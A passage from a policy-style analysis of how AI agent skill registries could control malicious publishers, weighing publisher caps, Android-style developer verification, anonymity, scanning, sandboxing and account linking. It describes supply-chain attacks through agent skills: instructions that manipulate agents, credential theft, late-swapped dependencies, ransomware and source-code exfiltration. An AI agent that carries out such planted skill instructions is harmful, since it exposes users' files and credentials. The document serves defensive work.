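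Defenders of a cap can reply that it would apply only to new accounts and that most publishers are small. The median publisher in Pandey and colleagues' sample had one listing. In the earlier scan of 31,132 skills, only about one publisher in eight had an account less than a year old. The marketplace could also review a publisher who submits a sixth skill instead of rejecting the skill. But the fewer accounts the cap covers, the easier it is for an attacker to avoid it by using an old account, perhaps a stolen one.

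### Android developer verification

Google is trying a much stronger form of publisher control on Android phones. Frey (2025) announced in *A new layer of security for certified Android devices* that apps would have to come from developers who had verified their identity with Google, even if users installed them from outside the Google Play store. Frey compared this to an airport ID check, which is separate from bag screening. The aim is to stop people who spread malware from returning under a new name after Google removes their app.

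Google's published evidence doesn't isolate the effect of identity checks. Frey reported over 50 times more malware from apps "sideloaded" from the internet (installed from outside an app store) than from Google Play. By March 2026, Google's *Android developer verification* (2026) put the figure at over 90 times. Google Play has verified developers since 2023, but it also screens their apps, so either practice could explain the difference. Comparing repeat offences on Google Play before and after 2023 would be more useful. Frey wrote that verification had helped there but gave no numbers.

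The rules took effect on 30 September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand. Researchers can't yet measure how they affect sideloaded malware, because this phase covers only apps from participating stores, according to Keverenge (2026) in *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here*. One of these stores, Google Play, already had identity checks. Google plans to start a worldwide rollout in January 2027 and extend it over several months to every source of apps, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Android developer verification will reach every install source, with a side door*. If Google publishes infection rates by country and source, researchers could compare each place's rates before and after the rules reach it.

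Frey quoted support from Brazil's banking federation, government ministries in Indonesia and Thailand, and the Developers Alliance, an industry group. The strongest opposition comes from open-source developers. F-Droid is a non-profit store that distributes only free and open-source apps. As heise's *F-Droid* explains, the store lets users confirm that an app matches its published source code, which doesn't require knowing the developer's real identity. F-Droid argued that it couldn't force volunteers to register with Google, and that it couldn't register their apps for them because that would give it the exclusive right to distribute them. It predicted that the rule would end the project as it exists today.

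The Keep Android Open campaign objects to the fee, the government ID and the requirement to accept Google's terms. It also argues that the rule takes away users' right to run whatever software they choose. Google has since answered part of this criticism. Students and hobbyists can open a free account with only an email address, but can share their apps with at most 50 devices. Experienced users can still install unregistered apps through what Google calls the advanced flow, which requires them to turn on a setting, restart the phone and wait 24 hours. The delay is meant to disrupt scams in which someone pressures the victim to install an app. Installing from a connected computer with ADB, a developer tool, involves no wait. Even so, Keverenge mentions a poll in which 82% of Android Authority's readers called the approach overkill or said it made Android less open.

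Google also says that registration takes less than ten minutes and that registered apps account for over 99% of installs. Neither figure settles F-Droid's objection. A volunteer may have ten minutes and still refuse to give Google an identity document. The share of installs doesn't show how many developers are affected. If 1,000 registered apps have a million installs each and 50,000 unregistered apps have 100 each, the registered apps account for 99.5% of installs but only 2% of apps. In a June Google update, *Android developer verification*, Forsythe (2026) wrote that registered apps covered "nearly all" installs on Google Play but only "a large majority" of those from elsewhere, so the developers who lose out are probably concentrated outside Google's store.

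The hobbyist account limits how many devices a publisher can reach instead of how many apps they can publish, and a similar limit would be useful for agent registries. Publishing Moonshine-100rze's 60 packages would take 12 accounts under a cap of five skills per account, while reaching their 14,285 downloads would take 286 accounts under a cap of 50 downloads per account. At $50 an account, switching from the skill cap to the download cap would raise the attacker's cost per download from about four cents to a dollar. At $1 an account, the download cap would raise it to only two cents. Honest publishers of little-used tools could publish as many as they liked, and the marketplace could review publishers when their tools became popular.

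A limit like this would be harder to enforce in agent registries. Google controls much of the software on certified phones, so it can check an app when someone installs it. A skill is an ordinary folder that people can copy from anywhere. ClawHub could limit downloads of its own copies, but a marketplace that sends users to GitHub could only stop listing a skill.

### Anonymity and newcomers

Some people with good reasons to stay anonymous would not publish if they had to pass identity checks. Someone who writes a tool for avoiding censorship may not want any company to hold a copy of their passport. Friedman and Resnick similarly argued that online support groups for people with AIDS could not function without some guarantee of anonymity.

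Their proposed compromise is a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier. A certificate provider checks that each person receives only one identifier for a particular community, but uses encryption so that the identifier doesn't reveal who the person is. A marketplace could then ban a publisher permanently without knowing their name. *Verified pseudonymity as governance technology* (Makridis, 2026) examines a similar approach to abuse in online discussions. The provider still has to establish that each person is applying for the first time, which is the expensive step in any identity system. An attacker could also pay other people to apply.

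Entry fees would preserve anonymity if people could pay them anonymously. Friedman and Resnick found that fees let a community trust newcomers from the start, but exclude people who would gain little from joining. They considered a time-consuming registration process worse in one respect, because it wastes the applicant's time, while a fee only transfers money. In a skill marketplace, a $50 fee would be trivial for a software company but might stop a student from publishing a free tool.

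Large companies could therefore gain from publisher controls even if nobody intended it. They can pay the fees and handle the paperwork, and Google offers tools for registering many apps automatically. If a marketplace also ranked verified publishers first, newcomers would struggle to attract the users they need to build a reputation. Registries have some reason to ask more of large publishers, since a takeover of their accounts could harm more people, but little reason to check their tools less. Scanners flagged skills from the 15 largest publishers at about the average rate, and attackers have published malware through Red Hat's own build system.

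### The registry operator's power

Whoever decides which publishers to trust also gains power over competitors and critics. Ticong (2025), in *Open-Source Android Apps at Risk Under Google’s New Decree*, quotes F-Droid board member Marc Prud'hommeaux's warning that Google's rule would create a "choke point". Google owns the largest Android store and would also decide which apps from other stores people could install normally. An agent marketplace operator that published its own tools might face the same conflict of interest.

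An operator could reduce this problem by publishing its reasons for bans and letting an outside body hear appeals. The Model Context Protocol project spreads the power more widely by supplying one set of data to many catalogues, each of which can choose which servers to list. However, a malicious publisher banned from one catalogue can stay in the others. A shared ban list would solve that, but whoever maintained it would hold much of the power that the separate catalogues were meant to divide.

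### Checking tools instead of publishers

A registry that checked every tool thoroughly would have less need to know who published each one. The automated part of that checking takes little compute. Liu and colleagues processed all 98,380 skills in about 72 hours on one 64-core server. When they looked again later in 2026, they found 12.6 times as many skills, which that server would need about 38 days to process at the same speed.

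Human review is the more expensive part. The original search left 762 skills for two researchers to review. At the same rate, the larger collection would leave about 9,600. If each review took half an hour, two reviewers per skill would need 9,600 hours, or more than five years of full-time work for one person. A large company could pay for this, but a volunteer project probably couldn't. Skipping human review isn't a good solution, because at most 1.1% of the skills flagged by text and code searches alone were malicious in the researchers' tests, or at least about 90 false alarms for every malicious skill.

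Scanners designed for ordinary software would also examine the wrong part of a skill. In the malicious skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed, 84.2% of the harmful techniques were in the written instructions and only 8.5% were in executable code. The researchers recommend comparing a skill's documented behavior with its actual behavior, since 73% of the malicious skills had a hidden function.

Even a perfect review can't detect malware that is created after it. According to Li and colleagues, researchers at SafeDep demonstrated in January 2026 a skill whose script relied on an outside package without naming a version. The package could be harmless or missing during the review, and an attacker could later publish a malicious version without changing the skill's own files. Requiring skill authors to name exact versions would prevent this and take little effort.

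Li and colleagues propose tying a user's approval of a skill to a fingerprint of its files, so that the agent asks again when the files change. Users who have to approve every small update may stop reading the requests, so the agent could ask only about larger changes. Neither version would have caught Air Security's skill, because a web page changed but the skill's files did not.

### Delays and limits on what tools can do

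Making users wait a few days for new releases helps only if somebody examines the releases in the meantime. Security companies and automated scanners often do this for popular npm packages. An obscure skill might go unexamined and be just as dangerous after the wait.

Restricting what a tool can do protects users whether its publisher is malicious, careless or the victim of a takeover. Li and colleagues describe a demonstration from December 2025 in which a skill for making GIF images downloaded ransomware and encrypted the user's files. Such a skill needs neither internet access nor access to every file on the computer. If the agent had run it in a sandbox containing only the images it was converting, the attack would have failed.

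The main objection is that many useful tools need broad access. A skill that edits documents may have to read and write files throughout a project. In February 2026 the security company Mitiga published a test skill presented as a software testing utility. It sent a project's entire source code to an outside server after four interactions with the user. Reading the code was a plausible part of its job, so a limit on file access wouldn't have helped much. Blocking connections to servers the author hadn't declared would have helped, but the skill format has no binding way for authors to declare servers. Li and colleagues conclude that adding one would require changing the format, which a single marketplace can't do.

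### Linking accounts

Registries can also look for signs that several accounts belong to the same actor. Liu and colleagues found that 83 of smp_170's 85 skills combined two techniques, collecting credentials and running a script downloaded from elsewhere. Only 5 of the other 72 malicious skills did. They argue that checking for this combination and searching for the 26 lines that all 85 skills share could have stopped the whole campaign with very little computation.

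Matching shared text would work just as well if the attacker had used 17 accounts, so it solves much of the Sybil problem when attackers publish copies. But the researchers already knew which text to look for. A new campaign would have different lines, and an attacker with an AI model could reword the instructions in every skill. Honest developers also copy each other's templates. It is therefore safest to use these links to choose which skills to review, rather than to ban every account that shares some text.

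### Liability and paid support

Making publishers legally liable for harm would mostly affect those a court can find. It might drive away volunteers who publish under their real names without deterring attackers who use disposable accounts. Marketplace operators and companies that sell agents can better afford to check tools, but making either liable would also give them a reason to reject unknown publishers, which would hurt newcomers as much as an identity rule would.

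Paying key maintainers helps honest publishers without restricting anyone else. The money could fund a second reviewer for releases or time to replace old credentials. The Rust simulation described earlier supports adding developers to key projects, but it is better evidence that this keeps tools maintained than that it keeps malware out.

### Positions on agent registries

Li and colleagues report that Anthropic, which introduced agent skills, advises users to install them only from trusted sources. This is a form of publisher-level control, but it leaves users to judge which sources to trust when they can see little more than a name and a download count. The Model Context Protocol project verifies that publishers have the right to the names they use and leaves most other checks to package registries and marketplaces.

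Li and colleagues want registries to do more about both publishers and tools, including mandatory review before publication and signatures from verified publishers. They cite a curated registry that already scans and signs skills. Liu and colleagues focus more on content, with separate checks for skills that steal data and skills that manipulate the agent, because a check designed for one tends to miss the other. Koc and colleagues also focus on scanning, with more than one scanner.

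OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used security guidance, lists supply chain compromise among the top risks for AI agents, according to Liu and colleagues. That is a reason to take the problem seriously, but not to prefer one kind of control over another. The Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, may have more influence over how tools are governed than any marketplace. It now oversees both the skill format and the Model Context Protocol, so it could require tools to declare the access they need and agents to enforce those declarations, whoever the publisher is.
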